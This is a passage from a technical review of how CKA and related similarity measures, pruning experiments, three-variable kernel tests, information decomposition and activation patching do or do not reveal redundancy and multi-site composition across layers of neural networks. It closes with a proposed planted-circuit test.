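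Accumulation cannot explain one of Usama and Jung's findings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers closely resembled the last few, although the l/m baseline predicts the lowest scores in the map for these pairs. They attribute this to the way normalisation changes the variance of the stream with depth. A large component that appears after the first few blocks and disappears before the last could also explain it, because it would make the middle layers differ from both ends. Recomputing the map without the leading component would help decide between these explanations.

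Usama and Jung then used the maps to halve the number of layers. They clustered similar layers, kept one from each cluster and trained the result briefly. On Qwen2.5-7B, clustering by cosine similarity gave a perplexity of 35.0, compared with 48.9 for CKA and 6.7 for the original model. They suggest that cosine similarity preserves detail about individual samples that CKA averages away. Cosine similarity's sensitivity to direction may also help, because the remaining blocks' weights were trained on inputs that carry information in particular directions. The comparison covers only one model, and their final method still uses CKA for four of the 13 models, where cosine similarity produced very uneven clusters.

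In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity depended heavily on which layer was kept from each cluster. Keeping the layer with the highest Block Influence gave 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its cluster gave 450. If the layers in a cluster performed the same function, this choice should have mattered little.

The strongest results for pruning by CKA come from robotics. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The method deletes layers that have high CKA with the layer before them, then trains the smaller model on the target task. On simulated tasks, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 93.9% for the model π₀ and from 93.9% to 93.0% for GR00T-N1.5. On ten tasks with physical robots, GR00T-N1.5's success rate rose from 73.5% to 75.9%. Selecting layers by CKA also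 worked better than selecting them by cosine similarity or at random, the reverse of the result for Qwen2.5-7B.

These models clearly had more layers than the tasks required. But the training came after the deletions, so the remaining layers could have learned to do what the deleted ones had done. The pruned model's activations collapsed into a narrow region after the deletions and spread out again after the training, which suggests that the deleted layers had been contributing.

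Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models through Domain-Aware Layer Selection*, had less success with CKA. They pruned two models that answer questions about images, then retrained them. Using CKA to choose which layers to remove usually worked no better than choosing at random, although CKA was the best method for the larger model on mathematics when they removed 10% of the layers. This was a weak test of CKA because they computed it from only nine averaged activation vectors per layer, and so few vectors can severely inflate the scores.

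### High similarity in models that no longer work

Similarity can also stay high when performance drops sharply. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, deleted half the layers from three language models and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy collapsed, yet the remaining layers had high CKA with layers of the original model. Some of this similarity is expected, because the states of a pruned model still contain many of the same updates.

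Most of the remaining discrepancy came from averaging over token positions. In the pruned Llama3-8B, the final layer's averaged activations best matched layer 24 of the original. At the decision token, from which the model gives its answer, the final layer best matched layer 9. The pruned model still represented the text much as a late layer of the original would, but its answer was at an earlier stage. CKA could detect the failure when Shi and colleagues applied it at the decision token.

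They also applied the model's output step to every layer to see when the correct answer became the model's top prediction. In the original Llama3-8B, this happened abruptly at layer 18. Deleting layers after that point did little damage, while deleting earlier ones caused the collapse. The output step may miss an answer that earlier layers hold in another form, so the model may work out the answer before it becomes readable at layer 18. The deletions are more direct evidence that the model needs the earlier layers.

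A single unit can also make layers look redundant. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. Its early layers had almost identical activations by cosine similarity, even when they were more than 15 layers apart. Much of this similarity came from one unit with very large values at every token position, and leaving that unit out of the calculation lowered the scores.

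Removing the same unit from LLaDA lowered accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated single words. Removing the largest unit from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. Conzelmann and colleagues compare LLaDA's unit to a constant offset. Centered CKA would ignore a truly constant unit, so cosine similarity is more vulnerable to this problem.

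The similarity was still partly informative. Even without the large unit, LLaDA's early layers were more alike than those of Llama-3.1-8B, and they also tolerated more compression. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed half of LLaDA's weights, accuracy was better if they took more from the early layers than if they took more from the late ones. This shows that some weights in the early layers are unnecessary, but not that whole layers are.

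### An ablation that would settle a claim of redundancy

An ablation removes part of a model to see what that part contributes. The right ablation depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that blocks 25 to 32 do little in a particular model, the test is to delete all eight together, keep the skip path and not retrain. Deleting them one at a time is not enough, because one block may make up for the loss of another. If the claim is true, the outputs should stay nearly the same on individual inputs and on every task the claim covers. Average perplexity is not a sufficient check because it can hide a failure on one kind of question.

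A second version of the test replaces each block's update with its average over many inputs. If deletion harms performance but this replacement does not, the later blocks depended only on a constant offset, and the deleted blocks were adding no information about the input. If both harm performance, the blocks are not redundant, even if CKA between layers 24 and 32 is high.

The other claim is that a shallower network could do the same job. A test of this claim can include further training after the blocks are deleted, but the result should be compared with a network that had the same number of blocks deleted at random and received the same training, and with a network of the reduced depth trained from the start. If the network with random deletions recovers just as well, the model has more layers than it needs, but the similarity map did not help identify which ones to remove.

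## What pairwise scores miss when a result depends on several sites

CKA compares two sites at a time. Three sites can therefore have a CKA of 0 for every pair, even when two of them together determine the third exactly.

People use "composition" for two relations between parts of a network. In multi-site composition, a value depends jointly on two or more sites and can't be recovered from any one of them alone. This relation is statistical, so enough recorded activations can reveal it in principle. Composition can also mean that a later component uses an earlier one's output, as when one attention head uses the output of another. That relation is causal, and recorded activations alone can't establish it.

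### Two sites that determine a third

In the earlier example with four inputs, a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose a third site holds their product, c = ab = (1, −1, −1, 1). This is the parity of a and b, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ.

The dot products a·b, a·c and b·c are all 0, so linear CKA is 0 for every pair. Other kernels that distinguish a site's two values also give 0, because each site takes those values equally often and centering therefore turns the kernel's Gram matrix into a multiple of the linear one. Yet a and b together determine c, even though neither alone helps predict it.

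Treating a and b as one joint site, [a, b], makes the relation detectable, but only with some kernels:

| Kernel for a and b together | CKA with c | CKA with a |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.71 |
| RBF, bandwidth 2 (the median distance) | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| RBF, bandwidth 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| RBF, bandwidth 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Squared dot product | 1 | 0 |
| Product of the centred kernels of a and b | 1 | 0 |

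The linear score is 0 because no weighted sum of a and b covaries with c. An RBF kernel detects part of the relation, but we cannot tell from its score of 0.47 that the joint site determines c completely. At a bandwidth of 0.2, the Gram matrix is nearly the identity, and the score is the same for a, b and c. The RBF kernel also becomes less sensitive as the number of units grows. At a bandwidth of 1, the score for the parity of ten units is only 0.007 over all 1,024 combinations of their values.

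The last row of the table comes from centering the Gram matrices of a and b separately and multiplying them entry by entry. The entry for inputs i and j is aᵢaⱼbᵢbⱼ = cᵢcⱼ, so the product is the Gram matrix of c. An RBF kernel on [a, b] is also a product of one kernel for a and one for b, but neither kernel is centered, so the result also contains the separate patterns of a and b, which lower the score.

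CKA can also be misleading in the opposite direction. It is 0.99998 between [a, b] and [a, b, 0.1c], because the third unit has only a hundredth of the variance of each of the others and the formula of Kornblith and colleagues squares that fraction. Yet a linear readout can recover the parity from the second site, by multiplying the third unit by 10, but not from the first.

A network usually needs an intermediate step to compute parity. For example, a hidden layer could have one unit that is 1 when both a and b are 1 (AND), and another that is 1 when at least one of them is (OR). Then c = 1 + 2(AND − OR). Linear CKA is 0.63 between [a, b] and the hidden layer, 0.45 between the hidden layer and c, and 0 between [a, b] and c. A similarity map that included the hidden layer would show the indirect connection between [a, b] and c, which a comparison of only those two sites would miss.

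The hidden layer could also use one unit for "a but not b" and another for "b but not a". *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compares these two ways of computing the same function and finds a negative correlation between their tables of distances. Linear CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.2, and all of that similarity comes from the parity pattern they share.

### Testing three sites at once

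HSIC, the measure underlying CKA, tests for dependence between two variables. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, extended it to three. Their test uses the Lancaster interaction, which compares the joint distribution of three variables X, Y and Z with what smaller groups of them can explain:

P(X,Y,Z) − P(X,Y)P(Z) − P(X,Z)P(Y) − P(Y,Z)P(X) + 2P(X)P(Y)P(Z)

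This is zero whenever one of the variables is independent of the other two taken together. If K, L and M are the centred Gram matrices of the three sites, the test statistic is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

With linear kernels and one unit per site, this statistic is the square of the average product of the three centred units. For a, b and c, the product is 1 on every input, so the statistic is 1. For three copies of a, the statistic is 0, even though every pair has a CKA of 1. The test and CKA therefore detect different kinds of relation.

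A statistic of zero doesn't rule out dependence. Sejdinovic and colleagues give an example with three binary variables, in which all three are 0 with probability 0.2, all three are 1 with probability 0.2, and each of the other six combinations has probability 0.1. The Lancaster interaction is zero, but no variable is independent of the other two. A pairwise measure would detect some dependence here, since linear CKA between any two of the variables is 0.04.

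In experiments on artificial data, Sejdinovic and colleagues made the sign of one coordinate of Z depend on the product of one coordinate of X and one of Y, and filled the remaining coordinates with noise. The interaction became harder to detect as they added noise dimensions. Their test still performed better with the added noise than an ordinary kernel test that treated X and Y as one joint variable.

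The test needs many more inputs at neural-network sites because they have far more dimensions. Suppose three sites have 512 independent units each, all with variance 1, and one unit at each site takes part in a parity relation. With linear kernels, the relation contributes 1 to the statistic. On 10,000 inputs, chance fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 1.6, even after removing each input's comparison with itself. For a unit shared by two sites, the standard deviation is only 0.07. Matching that precision with three sites would take about √512, or 23, times as many inputs.

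There are also many combinations to test. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 triples. If each layer has 32 heads, there are about 178 million triples of heads, so some will look related by chance unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests. For four or more variables, the formula sums over every way of dividing them into groups. There are 15 ways to divide four variables and 115,975 for ten.

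The usual shuffling test also assumes that inputs are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) extends the test to data with this kind of dependence, which would be useful for comparisons with one row per token.

### Synergy and what it costs to estimate

Information theory has a name for what a and b reveal about c only when taken together: synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the method for measuring it, partial information decomposition, to work by Williams and Beer in 2010. The method divides the information that two sources have about a target into four non-negative parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source, unique information (U₁ and U₂) from only one, and synergistic information (S) only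 from both together:

I(c; a, b) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(c; a) = R + U₁

I(c; b) = R + U₂

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits. In the parity example, I(c; a) and I(c; b) are both 0, so R, U₁ and U₂ are also 0. Since a and b together determine c, I(c; a, b) is 1 bit, all of it synergy.

I(c; a) + I(c; b) − I(c; a, b) equals R − S, so it does not determine R and S separately. It is −1 for parity and 1 for three copies of the same unit, but it is 0 both for a target with one bit each of R and S and for a target with neither.

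The three equations contain four unknowns, so solving them requires a separate definition of one part. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which decomposes information from attention heads and feed-forward steps, sets R to the smaller of the two single-source values. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a definition of unique information by Bertschinger and co-workers. These definitions can give different results. Suppose a later site stores both a and b. Each source then provides 1 bit of information about that site, and the two together provide 2. Under the first definition, 1 bit is redundant and 1 is synergistic, while under the second, 1 bit is unique to each source and there is no synergy. Because the residual stream stores earlier updates side by side, the first definition could show synergy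 between blocks whose outputs no later block has combined.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy between pairs of attention heads in several language models, including Gemma 3 4B. Interactions between heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a review that describes this approach, the pattern is absent in networks with random weights. Removing the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. Some of that difference is expected, because other heads can make up for the loss of a redundant one.

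According to the review, the calculation uses pairs because decomposing all the heads together is intractable. The calculation also reduces each head's output at each token to its length. Length has no sign, so a head that writes 1 for some tokens and −1 for others appears constant. Heads that carried a and b in this form would have no measurable synergy, even if a later head computed their parity.

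Information is also hard to estimate from a sample. A joint site with ten binary units can take 1,024 values. On 10,000 inputs, an estimate from simple counts would average about 0.07 bits of information about an unrelated binary target. The error is much larger with continuous activations. If every input has its own combination of values, simple counts make the joint site appear to have complete information about any target. Practical estimators avoid this by grouping or modelling the activations, so their results depend partly on the grouping or model used.

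### When one attention head reads another

Induction heads are the best-understood case of one component using another's output. They let a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie". At the position of "Curie", a head in the first layer records that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", an induction head in the next layer attends to the position with that record and copies the token there, which raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

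The induction head cannot find the right position without the first head's output, but the first head writes information about "Marie" and the induction head writes information about "Curie". Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens. In such a sequence, each token is independent of the next, so in an idealised version of this mechanism the CKA between the two heads' outputs would be 0 with unlimited inputs. Recording the outputs at different positions would not help, because the first head's output determines where the induction head attends, while the token at that position determines what the induction head writes.

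Two components can just as easily have similar outputs without either one using the other's. For example, two induction heads in the same layer may both copy "Curie" and have nearly identical outputs, but neither can receive the other's output as input, because heads in one layer work in parallel.

Elhage and colleagues looked for such connections in the weights. An attention head has two combined weight matrices. W_OV determines what the head writes when it attends to a position, and W_QK determines how it matches a query at the current position with keys at other positions. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, their score for composition through the keys is

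‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ · ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the superscripts identify the heads. The score is high if head 1 writes in directions that head 2 uses to choose where to look. A similar score replaces W_QK² with its transpose to test the queries, and another uses W_OV² to test whether head 2 copies what head 1 wrote. Even unrelated matrices have a score above zero, roughly 1/√d in a stream of d dimensions, or 0.04 for 512 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average for random matrices of the same shape.

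A two-layer model without feed-forward steps had substantial composition only through the keys, and only with one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. The original diagram of the composition scores contained an error caused by a software bug, and the corrected version is in the comments to the article.

Composition through copying can also create a new effective head. If two heads in successive layers each copy from the previous token, together they carry information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues tested whether such combinations mattered in their model by fixing the attention patterns and running the model repeatedly, removing the contributions that passed through more than a set number of heads. The combinations had little effect. This experiment left composition through queries and keys intact, so it did not test the mechanism behind induction heads.

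Scores computed from weights can show that one attention head is able to read another's output, but not that it does so on a particular input. The earlier head may rarely write in the directions the later head reads. The scores also omit routes through feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

### Measures that combine several layers

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) extends CKA to groups of layers. It converts each layer's centred Gram matrix into a table of probabilities for moving from one input to another. It then multiplies the tables from several layers and compares the result with a product computed the same way for another network. The measure is called AD-CKA, after the alternating diffusion method.

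Multiplying the tables keeps what the layers have in common. A move from input i to input j is likely only if some third input is close to i at one layer and close to j at the other. In the four-input example, moves in the table for a are only between inputs with the same value of a, and likewise for b. A move of one kind followed by a move of the other is equally likely to end at any of the four inputs. The product's entries are therefore all equal, and AD-CKA is 0 divided by 0. Multiplying the centred Gram matrices entry by entry, as the three-site test does, would give the parity instead.

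AD-CKA is still useful for comparing whole networks. On the ReSi benchmark, Khandait and Gerken tested whether similarity scores tracked differences in accuracy between networks trained from different starting weights. For the language model BERT, the rank correlation was 0.43 for AD-CKA and −0.06 for ordinary CKA. For an 18-layer residual network, AD-CKA's correlation was 0.17, below CKA's 0.36. The best choice of layers also varied between tests. Multiplying too many tables removes nearly all structure.

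Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, computed CKA between all pairs of sites in a model, with 11 sites per layer, and reduced each model's map of scores to one coordinate per site. They compared six pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained for reasoning, and looked for a run of layers whose coordinates had changed most. Because the coordinates come from pairwise scores, two models with the same map get the same coordinates, even if only one of them computes a parity.

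Lee and colleagues then ran a causal test by copying the weights of the chosen layers from each reasoning model into a matching model trained to follow instructions, without further training. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems they had used to choose the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two other sets. Copying the same number of layers from elsewhere lowered accuracy on average. Choosing layers by how much their CKA profiles had changed worked less well in all 18 comparisons, so it mattered how the map was summarised. The experiment shows that the chosen layers help as a group, but not which sites within the group depend on one another.

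Knowledge matrices leave hidden activations out of the comparison. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies networks with activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Near almost any input, each output of such a network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The knowledge matrix has one row for each output, containing each input's contribution followed by the constant, so the row adds up to the output.

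Here is a ReLU network that computes the parity of a and b:

2·ReLU(a + b − 1) + 2·ReLU(−a − b − 1) − 1

When both inputs are 1, the network behaves locally like 2a + 2b − 3, and its knowledge matrix is (2, 2, −3). When a is 1 and b is −1, both ReLU terms are zero and the matrix is (0, 0, −1). The contribution of a therefore depends on b, and pairwise CKA missed this joint dependence.

However, another network can compute the same parity as 1 − 2·ReLU(a − b − 1) − 2·ReLU(b − a − 1). Its matrix is (0, 0, 1) when both inputs are 1, because the two networks behave differently between the four inputs. If two networks behave the same way around an input, their matrices there are identical regardless of which layers do the computation. Armenta treats this invariance as an advantage, since rescaling or reordering hidden units doesn't change the matrix, but it also means the matrix can't show which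 distant sites combine. In Armenta's tests on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, ordinary activations from the layer before the output also outperformed the matrix with five of six detectors.

### What patching can establish

Activation patching replaces the activations at a site with those from another input and measures the change in the output. To find a joint effect, the researcher has to patch the sites separately and together. Suppose a and b are both 1, and the replacement values come from an input where both are −1. The table compares a network that adds a and b with one that multiplies them.

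| Sites patched | Output a + b | Output ab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| a | 0 | −1 |
| b | 0 | −1 |
| a and b | −2 | 1 |

The interaction is the output with both sites patched, minus the two outputs with only one site patched, plus the original output. It is 0 for the sum and 4 for the product. Patching both sites at once leaves the product unchanged, so an experiment that replaced a whole layer containing a and b could miss them. But when two sites are backups for each other, the output changes only if both are patched.

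Patching can also test whether one component uses another's output directly. The researcher changes an earlier head's output only in the input to a particular later head. If this has no effect on the later head's output across a wide range of inputs, the later head probably does not use the earlier one directly.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses patching to compare two models. The method learns a rotation for each model that gathers the activity relevant to behaviour into a few dimensions. It then copies the activity in those dimensions from one model into the other and checks whether the second model behaves as the copied value implies. Grant tested it mainly on counting tasks, where the correct internal variable is known. In one task, the model is shown 1 to 20 objects and must produce the same number of responses. The comparisons showed that recurrent networks can encode numbers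 differently depending on the task. Applying the method to multi-site composition would require copying two variables separately and together, as in the table.

Patching only part of a site carries a risk that patching the whole site does not. For example, a network might have three hidden units with values (x, x, 0), where x is 1 or −1, and an output equal to the first unit plus twice the third. Here x reaches the output only through the first unit, because the second has no effect on the output and the third is always 0.

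For an input with x = 1, we can patch the direction that combines the second and third units equally, using values from an input with x = −1. The hidden units then change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1), and the output changes from 1 to −1. The first unit has not changed. The output changes because the patch uses variation in the second unit to activate the third, which the network never uses on normal inputs, so the patched direction only appears to carry x. We can see this by patching the second and third units in full, which gives (1, −1, 0) and leaves the output at 1.

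The same thing can happen in trained models. In GPT-2, on sentences that require the model to choose between two names, patching one direction in a feed-forward layer pushed the prediction towards the wrong name. Patching the whole layer had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, such as Grant's when it learns its rotations, are especially prone to this problem. A researcher who finds such a direction should check that the patched activations resemble naturally occurring ones and that the effect passes through the expected later components.

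### Transcoders that skip a step

A transcoder is a trained replacement for a feed-forward step that predicts the step's output using a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret than the original units. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. This avoids repeating a feature at every layer where it persists, but it can also hide a step in a computation.

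A hand-built network with two feed-forward layers computes (p XOR q) AND (r XOR s), where XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. Four of the 16 possible inputs make the expression true. A cross-layer transcoder can use one first-layer feature for each of those four inputs, and each feature can write the final answer directly. In a test, a trained transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with no active feature in the second layer. But the network itself cannot compute the answer if the connection between its layers is cut.

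Training encourages this shortcut because the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active and how strongly. Once a feature is active in the first layer, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature later adds more. Informal experiments on the language model Gemma-2-2B were consistent with this explanation. Nearly all the contribution to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with a separate transcoder for each layer. Gemma's true computation is unknown, so this doesn't prove that the cross-layer version is the wrong one.

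CKA cannot settle such a disagreement because it compares the geometry of representations at the two layers without testing what lies between them. The more direct test is to remove what the early layer passes to the later one and see whether the model still gives the same answer.

### A planted circuit as a test for CKA

No published study appears to have tested CKA on a known multi-site composition in a trained model. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) probably comes closest. It trained small networks to output two features of varying difficulty and compared the networks using RSA. Two networks that both computed parities looked less similar to each other than either did to a network computing simple linear features. This is good evidence that similarity scores can misrepresent what networks compute, but the comparison was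 between networks, so it does not show whether scores between sites reveal how those sites combine.

*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained language models on artificial grammars built from smaller ones and used CKA to compare models with different starting weights. It notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that restricting a model to an extracted circuit, a subset of its components, largely preserved the geometry of the residual stream. This compares the circuit with the whole model and does not show which components within the circuit depend on one another.

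A direct test could use a small eight-block transformer. Its inputs would contain three independent bits, a, b and d, at random positions among other tokens. The researcher would set the weights of three components by hand and train the rest. A head in block 2 would write a at the final position, a head in block 3 would write b, and the feed-forward step in block 6 would write c = ab. After training, the researcher would use patching to check that these components still worked as planned.

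The control would be a second network, identical except that the component in block 6 would write d, which does not depend on a or b, instead of c. Every pair among a, b and d has a CKA of 0, as does every pair among a, b and c. A measure that detects multi-site composition should distinguish the two networks, but even a perfect pairwise measure could not do so from these values alone.

The comparison should use the updates as well as the residual stream, because accumulation would make the residual stream states similar in both networks. It should also vary the planted values' share of the variance at each site, from 50% to 0.1%, and the number of inputs, from 1,000 to several hundred thousand. The researcher would then apply debiased CKA, the three-site test, composition scores and patching to ten pairs of networks with different starting weights.

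If the CKA maps reliably distinguished the networks, that would mean training had left traces around the planted components, as the AND and OR units do in the small example. Pairwise maps would then be more informative about composition than the parity example suggests. If only the three-site test and patching succeeded, we could judge whether the three-site test would work on ordinary language models from the number of inputs and the share of variance at which it began to fail. Training more networks on the same task without planted components would show whether the answer also holds for circuits that form through training alone.
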